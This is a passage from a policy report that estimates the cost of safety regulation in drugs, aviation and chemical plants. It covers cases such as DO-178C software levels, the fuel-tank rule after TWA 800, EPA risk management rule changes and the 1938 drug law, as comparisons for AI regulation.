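Accelerated approval moves part of the cost to after the launch, when the company has revenue but less reason to hurry. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 (*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, 2024). After more than five years, only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Congress responded to such delays in 2022 by letting the FDA require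 a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

The FDA has relaxed its demands further since 2025. That April it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of biological drugs, and in June it offered some companies reviews of one or two months for drugs it considers national priorities. In February 2026 its leaders announced that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial, supported by other evidence, instead of two.

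The change to one trial is smaller than it sounds. Since 1997, Congress had allowed the FDA to accept a single trial, and 27 of the 59 drugs in Moore's earlier sample had only one. The median pivotal trial in that sample cost $19 million, so dropping one would typically save a few percent of the cost of developing a drug. It would save little time if the company would otherwise have run both trials at once. But relying on a single trial makes it more likely that a useless drug will look effective by chance.

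## Estimating the cost of aviation safety rules

An airliner, like a medicine, needs a regulator's approval before it can go into service, but the spending on safety continues for as long as it flies. Manufacturers have to prove that a design is safe, and airlines have to train pilots, limit their hours and maintain aircraft under approved programs. Air traffic control and airport security add further costs, which passengers and taxpayers mostly pay.

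There doesn't seem to be a credible estimate of the total cost of aviation safety rules, even for the United States. The cost of safety is too hard to separate from the cost of ordinary operation. Air traffic control prevents collisions, for example, but it also lets a busy airport handle far more flights. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does estimate the cost of individual rules, and those figures give a partial picture.

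### How certification effort rises with severity

Regulators demand more proof where a failure would do more harm. In a large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the plane must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Instead, DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, sets five levels of how thoroughly developers must work.

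| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The levels differ in how much testing they require. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At Level C, the tests must run every line of code, and one test with both conditions true may be enough. Level B also requires a test in which the program blocks reverse thrust. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition affects the result by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled.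 A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests at Level A but two at Level B.

Published estimates of the extra cost come mainly from consultants who sell certification services, and they are closer to rules of thumb than measurements. Vance Hilderman, one of the best known, estimates that the rules add roughly 20 to 40 percent to the cost of ordinary careful development for experienced teams, and 75 to 150 percent for many others. The largest increase between levels is from Level D to Level C, around a third. Level A costs only slightly more than Level B, despite the extra tests.

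Manufacturers apply Level A only to the few functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, such as flight controls. A seat-back screen may need no assurance work. Concentrating spending on the most dangerous functions is also one proposal for reducing the alignment tax in AI. Manufacturers can also avoid some certification work by modifying an old design, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### Fuel tanks after TWA 800

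On July 17, 1996, the centre fuel tank of a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island and killed all 230 people on board. The tank was nearly empty, and air-conditioning equipment underneath had heated the remaining fuel into an explosive vapour.

Pumping nitrogen-enriched air into a fuel tank leaves too little oxygen for the vapour to burn. In 2001 an advisory committee with many industry members estimated that such a system would cost more than $10 billion and concluded that it wasn't worth it. FAA engineers then developed a much simpler system. The final rule, FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), came 12 years after the crash and let companies choose the technology. It applied to new aircraft within two years and required airlines to retrofit passenger jets built after 1991, according to AviationPros' *New Rule Reduces Risk of Fuel Tank Flammability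 on Passenger Jets* (2008).

According to news reports, the FAA estimated that the equipment would cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000 per aircraft and the whole program about $1 billion. For a $50 million jet, the equipment would cost at most 0.6 percent of the aircraft's value. The airlines' trade group, the Air Transport Association (2008), nevertheless told the White House that it could not support the proposal as written.

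Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the FAA found that the benefits "justify" the costs, a looser test than requiring benefits to exceed costs. The FAA also stressed that events as rare as tank explosions are hard to model. A rule that prevents one disaster on average may prevent none or several, so the average alone is a poor guide. American airlines have had no such explosion since 1996, but explosions were so rare before the rule that this is weak evidence that the rule worked.

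### Cockpit doors after September 2001

After hijackers seized four airliners on September 11, 2001, Congress ordered stronger cockpit doors and directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to issue the rule without first asking for public comment (FAA 2002). The FAA published the rule in January 2002. American operators of about 5,800 aircraft had to comply by April 2003, according to Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline*.

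Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* reports an official estimate of $12,000 to $17,000 per door, and $92.3 million to $120.7 million for all airlines over ten years, including the extra fuel needed to carry heavier doors. According to FreightWaves, Congress had appropriated $100 million to help pay these costs. By the FAA's figures, that would have been enough to buy and install every door.

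Mark Stewart and John Mueller's *A risk and cost-benefit assessment of United States aviation security measures* (2008) put the cockpit doors at $30,000 to $50,000 each and about $40 million a year in total, three to four times the official estimate. Even so, they calculated that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for air marshals. Both results depend on guesses about how often hijackers would otherwise succeed.

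No hijacker has since taken over an American airliner, although passengers are also much more likely to fight back now. But the doors made it possible for a Germanwings co-pilot to lock the captain out of the cockpit in 2015 and fly the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people.

### Tired pilots and the cargo exemption

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Investigators criticized the pilots' response to the stall and found that both pilots were probably tired. Congress responded in 2010 with a law requiring new FAA rules on fatigue and pilot qualifications, as ISHN's *In wake of plane crash FAA sets new pilot qualification standards* notes.

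Congress left the details of the fatigue rule to the FAA, so cost-benefit analysis could still shape it. The agency finished the rule in December 2011, with limits that vary by time of day. For example, a pilot who reports for duty between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. may fly for at most eight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2012). The FAA estimated that the rule would cost passenger airlines $297 million over ten years and produce benefits of $247 million to $470 million.

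The FAA exempted cargo airlines from its rest rule. Their trade group had argued in a White House briefing that the proposal offered "virtually no safety benefits" (Cargo Airline Association, 2011), while pilots' unions called the exemption a mistake. In 2012 the agency estimated that including cargo would cost $550 million and bring benefits of no more than $31 million (Occupational Health & Safety, *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators*, 2012). After receiving comments and changing its method, the FAA (2014) lowered the cost to $452 million and the benefits to $3 million, or $10 million in the high case.

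Cargo pilots get as tired as other pilots and often fly at night. The rule's benefits for cargo flights are small because a cargo crash usually kills two or three people instead of a hundred. Between the two analyses, in August 2013, a UPS cargo jet crashed in Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. Investigators listed the first officer's fatigue as a contributing factor. At $10 million per life, preventing that crash would have been worth at least $20 million, so a benefit of $3 million implies that the FAA thought the rule was unlikely to prevent even one such crash.

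### The 1,500-hour requirement

Congress itself set the number of flight hours that airline pilots need. Before the 2010 law, a first officer could join an airline with as few as 250 hours, according to AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025). The law required every airline pilot to hold the highest grade of licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours. This requirement would have taken effect in August 2013 even if the FAA had done nothing. The FAA could mainly decide which exceptions to allow. Its *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) lets some military pilots qualify with 750 hours and graduates of approved aviation degrees with 1,000.

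GAO's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* lists the rule as non-major, which normally means an economic effect below $100 million a year. That figure seems too low unless it excludes the 1,500-hour requirement because Congress had already imposed it. Suppose a new pilot spends 18 months building hours as an instructor and earns $50,000 a year less than an airline would pay. The requirement then costs that pilot $75,000. If there are 5,000 new airline pilots a year, the annual total is $375 million.

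The safety benefit of the 1,500-hour rule is doubtful. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the rule wouldn't have kept either of them out of the cockpit. European airlines hire pilots with around 200 hours and have a similar safety record, though their training is more structured. Regional airlines blame the rule for pilot shortages and lost service to small towns. Pilots' unions defend it, and they have a financial interest because scarcity raises pay. Attempts in Congress to loosen the rule failed in 2023 and 2024.

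### The dispute after the 2025 Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Airliners already carried a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, but it doesn't give those commands close to the ground, where they could be dangerous.

The argument since then has been about ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives broadcasts from other aircraft and can show nearby traffic to the pilots. In 2010 the FAA required most aircraft in busy airspace to have ADS-B Out by 2020. According to The Air Current, the agency left out ADS-B In because performance standards were immature and it couldn't calculate the cost. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't make rules, had recommended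 ADS-B In since 2008.

*This $50,000 Safety Fix Is Dividing the Aviation Industry and Washington*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, says that a retrofit could cost $50,000 or more per aircraft and that hundreds of planes may not be compatible. FAA head Bryan Bedford told the NTSB in May 2026 that his agency wouldn't require the equipment unless Congress acted.

AVweb's *NTSB* reports that Representative Sam Graves, a Republican opponent, told the House there were about 5,500 commercial aircraft to equip. At $50,000 each, that is $275 million. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, preventing one collision like Washington's is worth $670 million, before counting the aircraft. The retrofit would pass a simple cost-benefit test if it had a better than 41 percent chance of preventing one such crash during its life. It is far from certain that the chance was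 that high, because fatal collisions involving American airliners had become extremely rare. The retrofit would also work only if the other aircraft was broadcasting, and the Army helicopter had its ADS-B Out switched off.

Some airlines have installed ADS-B In without waiting for a mandate. American began adding it to its fleet of more than 300 Airbus A321s in 2019, partly for efficiency. AVweb's *Survey Points To ADS-B In Readiness Gap* reports that an FAA evaluation with American in Dallas recorded four to five more landings per runway per hour and 490,000 pounds of fuel saved in the first year. That much fuel is worth only about $200,000, so most of the commercial value must come from the extra landings. In a survey the article cites, 47 percent of airline managers said their company had equipped at least part of its fleet. But the survey came from a company that sells the equipment,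 and 34 percent of respondents didn't know the difference between ADS-B In and ADS-B Out.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The bill failed in the House in February 2026, when the vote of 264 to 133 fell one short of the two-thirds majority that the procedure required, according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*. In April the House instead passed the ALERT Act by 396 to 10. That bill set a deadline of December 31, 2031, for many aircraft and gave the FAA more freedom to choose the technology, according to AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* (2026).

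CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports that on November 17 the House and Senate announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on planes in crowded airspace. Negotiators still have to settle the rules for military aircraft, and the bill's sponsors hope to pass it by the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

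### Adding up the rules

| Measure | Estimated cost | Role of cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | About $1 billion | FAA judged the cost justified |
| Cockpit doors | $92–121 million over ten years (official); about $400 million (Stewart and Mueller) | Congress ordered the rule |
| Pilot fatigue | $297 million over ten years | Kept cargo airlines out |
| 1,500 hours | Perhaps $375 million a year (illustration) | Congress set the number |
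| ADS-B In | About $275 million, once | FAA declined in 2010; Congress may now require it |

American airlines take in roughly $250 billion a year. Paying for the tanks, doors, fatigue rule and ADS-B In within a single decade would cost them about $200 million a year, or less than 0.1 percent of revenue. Adding the illustrative figure for the 1,500 hours raises the total to about 0.2 percent. These rules caused years of conflict, but their costs were tiny compared with the safety costs imposed on cars or reactors.

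The larger costs are for security and air traffic control. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers, spends more than $10 billion a year, equivalent to about 4 percent of airline revenue. Passengers pay part of this through a fee on each trip, and taxpayers cover much of the rest. Congress also recently provided $12.5 billion as a first payment towards modernizing air traffic control, a subject of the hearing that Ryan (2026) describes in *Senate Hearing Focuses On ADS-B In Mandate*.

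### Safety that airlines would pay for anyway

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline safety* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. In the almost 16 years between the Colgan crash and the Washington collision, accidents on American passenger airlines killed only two passengers.

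The mandates above can't explain most of this, because the death rate had been falling for decades before any of them. Better engines, simulators and cockpit warning systems all helped. Regulators required some of these, and airlines adopted others voluntarily. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings airlines, manufacturers and the FAA together to study data and agree on improvements, mostly without new rules. It says its work helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

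Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft, bring lawsuits and frighten customers. The discount airline ValuJet lost so much public trust after a 1996 crash that it took the name of a smaller airline it had bought. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) found that an airline's share price fell significantly after crashes that were its own fault, but not after others.

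But this incentive may be too weak. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) that shareholders' average loss after a serious accident was much smaller than the accident's total cost to society. An airline that considered only its share price would therefore spend too little on safety, though probably more than a trivial amount.

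The estimated cost of safety rules depends heavily on what airlines would do without them. Maintenance, for example, accounts for roughly a tenth of airlines' operating costs, and nearly all of it follows programs that regulators have approved. If unregulated airlines would cut maintenance spending by a tenth, the rules add about 1 percent to their operating costs, compared with about 5 percent if they would cut it by half. Nobody has observed a modern airline without safety rules, so the true figure could be at either end of that range or outside it.

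## Estimating the cost of chemical plant safety rules

Most people who live near a chemical plant never buy anything from it, so its owner can endanger them without losing sales, whereas an airline that crashes loses passengers. European and American governments began to regulate this danger closely after two disasters. Officials forecast that the main American rules would cost the chemical industry well under 1 percent of its sales, but the government has alternately tightened and loosened one of them over the past decade.

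### Seveso and Bhopal

On July 10, 1976, workers at a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, stopped a batch of trichlorophenol partway through and left for the weekend. The mixture overheated until a safety disc burst, releasing a cloud that contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. More than a week passed before residents learned what was in the cloud. Nobody died at the time, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. Officials evacuated more than 700 people and had tens of thousands of animals slaughtered.

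The local authorities hadn't known what the plant could release, so the first Seveso directive, which the European Community adopted in 1982, made companies identify their major hazards and report them to the government. A 1996 directive added formal safety management systems and restrictions on building near hazardous sites. A third, in 2012, updated the list of chemicals and gave the public more information. Plants with large amounts of dangerous substances fall into a lower or upper tier, and those in the upper tier must also submit a detailed safety report.

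The second, much worse disaster began on the night of December 2, 1984, when water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent a cloud of toxic gas over the city. Managers had turned off the tank's refrigeration, the flare for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber couldn't neutralize it all. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while other investigators blamed careless pipe cleaning. *Non-Digital Method of Process Safety Management (PSM) Compliance* (Narang, 2024) gives a toll of more than 2,000 deaths, close to the first official count. Estimates that include later deaths reach 15,000 or more.

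Union Carbide made the same chemical in West Virginia, where a leak of another toxic substance sent more than 100 people to hospital in 1985. In 1986 Congress passed a right-to-know law that required companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they stored and to publish their toxic emissions each year.

That law was mainly about information, but in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress ordered two rules on how plants operate. The amendments passed a year after an explosion killed 23 workers at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a process safety management standard in 1992 to protect workers. The EPA followed in 1996 with its risk management program, which protects the surrounding community.

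### What a plant has to do

Suppose a company makes bleach and keeps 20 tonnes of chlorine, about 44,000 pounds, in one tank. OSHA's standard applies to any process with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and the EPA's program applies to any with more than 2,500. The plant would also fall into the lower tier of Europe's rules if it were there, since that tier starts at 10 tonnes. If the company could operate while keeping only 1,400 pounds at a time, it would avoid all three rules and its neighbours would be safer.

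The company first has to document the process, including the properties of chlorine and the pressures its equipment can withstand. A team then works through what could go wrong, such as a hose splitting during unloading or moisture getting into a pipe and corroding it. The company must resolve the team's recommendations. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Standard* requires it to update the analysis at least every five years and keep it for the life of the process.

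Management of change means reviewing any alteration before making it. A mechanic might replace a steel valve with a titanium one because titanium resists wet chlorine. But titanium can catch fire in dry chlorine, and a review should identify the mistake. Another requirement, mechanical integrity, makes the company inspect and test tanks, pipes, relief valves and alarms on a schedule. Bhopal had several safety systems that would have failed such an inspection.

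The company must also train its workers, plan for emergencies and audit its own compliance at least every three years. The EPA requires it to calculate how far a toxic cloud would travel if the whole tank emptied in ten minutes, and to coordinate its emergency plans with the local fire department.

The EPA sorts processes into three programs by the danger they pose. The chlorine tank would be in Program 3, the strictest. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains that this program's accident-prevention requirements are essentially the same as OSHA's. A company that already complied with OSHA's standard therefore had little extra prevention work to do in 1996. Only the work that the EPA rule added, such as modelling the cloud, counts towards its cost.

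### The forecast cost

When OSHA (1992) issued its standard, it forecast a cost of $888.7 million a year for the first five years and $405.8 million a year for the next five. OSHA expected the cost to fall because companies would have finished analyzing their existing processes. Hazard analysis accounted for 53 percent of the cost in the first five years, and management of change for another 20 percent. The forecast covered 24,939 workplaces, so the average cost per workplace was about $36,000 a year in the first five years and $16,000 a year in the next five.

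OSHA's final estimate is a forecast of the cost attributable to the standard. OSHA estimated how much of the required work companies already did and left out California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had their own laws. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reports that OSHA forecast $637.7 million a year when it proposed the standard in 1990. The final figure for the early years was 39 percent higher.

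OSHA calculated that if large workplaces passed on the entire cost to customers, their prices would rise by an average of no more than 0.07 percent, and by at most 0.7 percent in any major industry. If they passed on nothing, their profits would fall by about 1.2 percent. The effect on small workplaces would be larger, with costs of 0.23 percent of revenue and a 3.4 percent fall in profits during the first five years.

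Those averages cover 127 industry groups, many of which handle few dangerous chemicals. A harsher test is to treat the cost as if chemical manufacturers had paid all of it. The table does this for OSHA's standard and the EPA's 2024 revision of its risk management program, using rounded sales figures. It also includes pollution control costs from a Census Bureau survey.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Chemical industry sales | Share |
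|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standard, years 1–5 | $889 million | $300 billion (1992) | 0.30% |
| OSHA standard, years 6–10 | $406 million | $300 billion (1992) | 0.14% |
| EPA revision of 2024 | $257 million | $600 billion | 0.04% |
| Pollution control, 2005 survey | About $6.5 billion | $600 billion | 1.1% |

The survey is based on what manufacturers reported spending, so it is a useful check on the agencies' forecasts. But it covers much more than accident prevention. Most of the money went to treating routine emissions and waste, and companies would have spent some of it anyway. The survey also wasn't designed to capture spending on workers' safety. Still, it makes it look very unlikely that accident rules would cost 5 or 10 percent of sales.

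OSHA expected the standard to more than pay for itself eventually. It forecast annual savings of $719.9 million at first and $1.44 billion later, from less property damage, fewer shutdowns and more productive workers. These forecasts are somewhat doubtful, because if companies could have saved $1.44 billion by spending $406 million, most should have done so without a rule. OSHA argued that private markets underinvest in safety because workers lack information about risks and companies don't bear the full cost of injuries. That doesn't explain why companies would ignore their own savings, so the gross cost is the safer figure to use.

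The cost was low partly because the 14 elements Congress listed in the 1990 law were mainly planning, procedures and training, so most of the expense was staff time. A company had to buy new equipment only if its analysis found a problem that needed it.

OSHA could legally have imposed much higher costs on chemical plants. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that OSHA must show that a health standard is feasible, but not that its benefits exceed its costs. OSHA considers a standard feasible even if it means "disaster for some marginal firms", as long as it doesn't threaten the existence of the industry. The agency had once rejected a limit on cotton dust that might have required mills to rebuild 90 percent of their weaving rooms. A price increase of 0.07 percent is far too small to threaten the chemical industry's existence, so the chemical plant standard is weak evidence of the largest cost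 the industry could have borne.

### What happened afterwards

Nobody seems to have measured the total cost of OSHA's standard since 1992. More than 30 years later, Narang was still proposing a method for correcting the original estimate.

The evidence on accidents is better, because plants in the EPA's program have to report serious ones. James Belke's *Chemical Accident Risks in U.S. Industry* (2000) counted roughly 1,900 accidents and 33 deaths in the first reports, which covered about five years, mostly before the program's 1999 compliance deadline. That is about 380 accidents and six or seven deaths a year. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts just over 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths since 2004, or roughly 130 accidents and five or six deaths a year. Earthjustice campaigns for stricter rules, but its tally comes from the companies' own reports.

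Accidents fell by about two-thirds, while deaths fell only slightly. The number of plants in the program also fell, but by much less than accidents did. The rules probably contributed, but there is no comparison group of similar plants without them, and better equipment may have helped too.

The death counts also cast doubt on OSHA's forecast of benefits. OSHA estimated that the kinds of accidents the standard was meant to prevent killed 330 people a year, and that full compliance would save 264 of them. The EPA's program covers fewer workplaces and only listed chemicals, but those differences can hardly explain the gap between 330 deaths and six or seven. By OSHA's figures, the standard would cost about $1.5 million per death prevented in years 6 to 10, before counting any savings. If it prevented a tenth as many deaths, the figure would be $15 million.

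### REACH and the cost of testing chemicals

REACH, a European Union law that took effect in 2007, regulates chemicals themselves, whereas the Seveso directives regulate plants, and it is closer to the rules for medicines. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, with data on its hazards, before selling it. The law covers old substances as well as new ones, while the American law of 1976 largely exempted those already on the market. Companies had until 2010 to register the substances they sold in the largest quantities and until 2018 for the smallest.

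In 2003 the European Commission forecast direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years, or about €210 million a year. The European chemical industry sells roughly €500 billion of products a year, so the annual cost was about 0.04 percent of sales. Costs to companies that use chemicals raised the forecast total to between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion. An industry-funded German study had predicted that Germany would lose more than 2 million jobs in the most pessimistic scenario.

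A 2012 review for the Commission put the cost of the first registration deadline at about €2.1 billion. With two deadlines still to come, the total direct cost was almost sure to exceed the Commission's forecast. Even at twice the forecast, it would average less than 0.1 percent of sales over the 11 years. The Commission's forecast was too low, but the industry's worst-case estimate was much less accurate.

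As with the American coke ovens, costs were low partly because some companies did not fully comply with the law. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found that about a third of the registrations it checked for high-volume chemicals lacked required data.

REACH may also have removed substances from the market. The Commission expected companies to withdraw 1 to 2 percent of them because registration would make them unprofitable. It also expected companies to register about 30,000 substances, but they had registered only about 21,500 by the 2018 deadline. Withdrawals don't necessarily account for the whole gap, because the original count was a guess and some companies qualified for exemptions or cut production to less than a tonne a year. Not every withdrawal is a loss, since REACH is partly meant to drive the most dangerous substances out of use.

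### The rule that keeps changing

In April 2013 a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people and damaged more than 150 off-site buildings. President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety, and the EPA tightened its risk management program in January 2017, a week before he left office. The chemical that exploded, ammonium nitrate, wasn't on the program's list of regulated chemicals, and the new rule didn't add it.

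Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) summarizes the main additions. Chemical, paper and petroleum companies had to consider safer technologies, and some plants had to hire outside auditors. Companies also had to coordinate with local emergency services and give the public more information. The EPA estimated the cost at about $132 million a year.

Companies had until 2021 or 2022 to comply with most of these requirements. An industry coalition petitioned the EPA to reconsider within weeks of President Trump's inauguration, and in December 2019 the agency rescinded most of the new prevention requirements, forecasting savings of about $88 million a year. It kept the duty to coordinate with emergency services, which had taken effect in 2018.

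The Biden administration restored many of the provisions in March 2024 and went further. The EPA's proposed version would have cost about $76 million a year, but the final rule cost about $257 million, mostly because it required some plants to adopt safer measures as well as study them. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) explains that these plants had to adopt at least one practicable passive measure, one that works without anyone or anything activating it, or an equally protective combination of other measures. A passive measure for the chlorine tank might be a sealed building around it. Most of the requirements apply from May 2027.

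The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to remove most of the additions. The EPA estimates that this would save a net $235 million to $242 million a year. About $168 million of the gross savings would come from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer measures. Outside audits account for at most $7.5 million and public information for $12.7 million.

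| Year | Change | EPA's yearly estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Tightened | $132 million cost | Most provisions never took effect |
| 2019 | Loosened | $88 million saved | Replaced in 2024 |
| 2024 | Tightened | $257 million cost | Most provisions apply from May 2027 |
| 2026 | Loosening proposed | $235–242 million saved | Not final by early December |

The dispute is about security as well as money. Officials have worried for decades that terrorists could use information about hazardous plants, and in 1999 Congress restricted public access to companies' worst-case calculations, as Mondaq notes. The EPA now cites security as a reason to limit what the public can see.

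The EPA also argues that no specific data show that the newer requirements prevent accidents. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency points to a fall in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as evidence that the older rules were working. The fall is evidence that plants were becoming safer without the newer requirements. But data on the safer-technology requirement are scarce because no plant has yet had to comply with it under federal rules, although the EPA has adopted it twice.

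The EPA would keep a weaker version of the requirement, in which a company analyzes safer technologies only when it designs a new process. This costs less because changing a plan is cheaper than changing a finished plant, just as moving a pipe in a reactor was cheaper before the concrete was poured. It would also leave existing plants as they are, including those closest to homes.

Whether the 2024 rule is worth its cost depends mostly on whether it would prevent rare disasters. Earthjustice's tally includes $6.74 billion in property damage since 2004. Valuing each death at $10 million brings the total for deaths and property damage to somewhat under $400 million a year. The rule would have to prevent about two-thirds of that harm to cover its cost, which seems too much to expect. But the tally leaves out lost production, and this calculation puts no value on injuries or evacuations. At the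 same value per death, an accident that killed 3,000 Americans would cost $30 billion. Preventing one such accident every 117 years would be enough to cover the rule's cost, though nobody knows whether the rule would do that.

Comments on the proposal have closed. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule by the end of the year, but the EPA did not appear to have issued one by early December. Until it does, companies have to decide whether to spend money on requirements that may be dropped before May. The lawsuits over the earlier versions are mostly still pending but inactive, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), which predicts that the next version will be challenged in court too. The core requirements from 1992 and 1996 have stayed in force throughout, and the current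 proposal would bring the EPA's program closer to OSHA's standard again.

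## Checking whether a catastrophe was needed

The chemical plant rules of the 1990s came after Bhopal and a deadly explosion in Texas, and American airlines fitted safer fuel tanks and stronger cockpit doors only after many people had died. If governments impose large safety costs only after disasters, the costs these industries bore are poor evidence of what AI developers could be made to bear before a disaster.

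### Focusing events

Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland describes them as sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. The public and officials learn of the event at about the same time, so the people responsible have little chance to manage the news first.

Interest groups then argue over what the event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that groups often tried to expand or contain those issues. After an oil spill, for example, environmentalists might demand stronger hulls for all tankers, while the shipping company might blame one careless captain.

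After a catastrophe, advocates who already have a bill have an advantage because they can present it as the answer while people are still paying attention. Birkland (2018) notes that an event makes the arguments for particular policies more effective. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, by the historian Balleisen (2014), lists several factors that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. The first is how much a government had already invested in reforms that had stalled.

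A disaster could get a stalled law passed, or it could make the law stricter than it would otherwise have been. The two main American drug laws are useful cases because a bill was already before Congress when each disaster happened.

### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

Carpenter and Sin write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They examine one of the standard examples, the American drug law of 1938.

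In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. The company's chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, not realizing it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. The company made and distributed 240 gallons. Patients drank only about six gallons before officials recovered the rest, but 71 adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

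The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal means of recovering it.

By then Congress had been considering a new drug law for four years. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version in June 1933. The Senate passed a bill in 1935 and another in March 1937, and the House passed its own in 1936, but the two chambers couldn't agree on which agency should police advertising. Cavers, who helped draft the original bill and admits to being a biased judge of its history, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. He thought newspapers and magazines ignored the bill largely because they feared losing advertising revenue. The *New York Times* apparently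 mentioned it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

The American Medical Association received the first reports of deaths on October 11, 1937, and President Roosevelt signed the law on June 25, 1938, eight and a half months later.

The poisonings changed what the law required. Cavers thought the disaster could easily have happened even under one of the earlier versions of the bill, which would have given the FDA better grounds to seize the drug, but only after it was on sale. The drafters had deliberately kept the FDA as a policing agency, and Cavers believed a more ambitious licensing system would have failed politically. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate, and Congress put a similar House version into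 the main law. The bill that had been stalled for four years did not contain this requirement, which began premarket approval for American medicines.

The deaths had much less effect on unrelated parts of the bill. In March 1938 Congress settled the dispute over advertising in favour of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that many drug makers preferred. Apple growers, who worried about limits on pesticide residues, won a new way to challenge the government's rules in court, though negotiators weakened it at the end.

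Officials also used the disaster to push for a stronger law. The FDA's head, Walter Campbell, publicly complained that he had to pursue a lethal drug on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding." Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, describes a long history of FDA officials exploiting opportunities to expand their influence.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

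Senator Kefauver mainly wanted to make drugs cheaper. His bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and would also have weakened their patents so that competitors could sell the same drugs. In June 1962 officials from the Kennedy administration and the drug industry presented his subcommittee with a substitute that left out the patent provisions. Kefauver protested, the administration withdrew its support, and the bill was "all but dead", according to Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform*.

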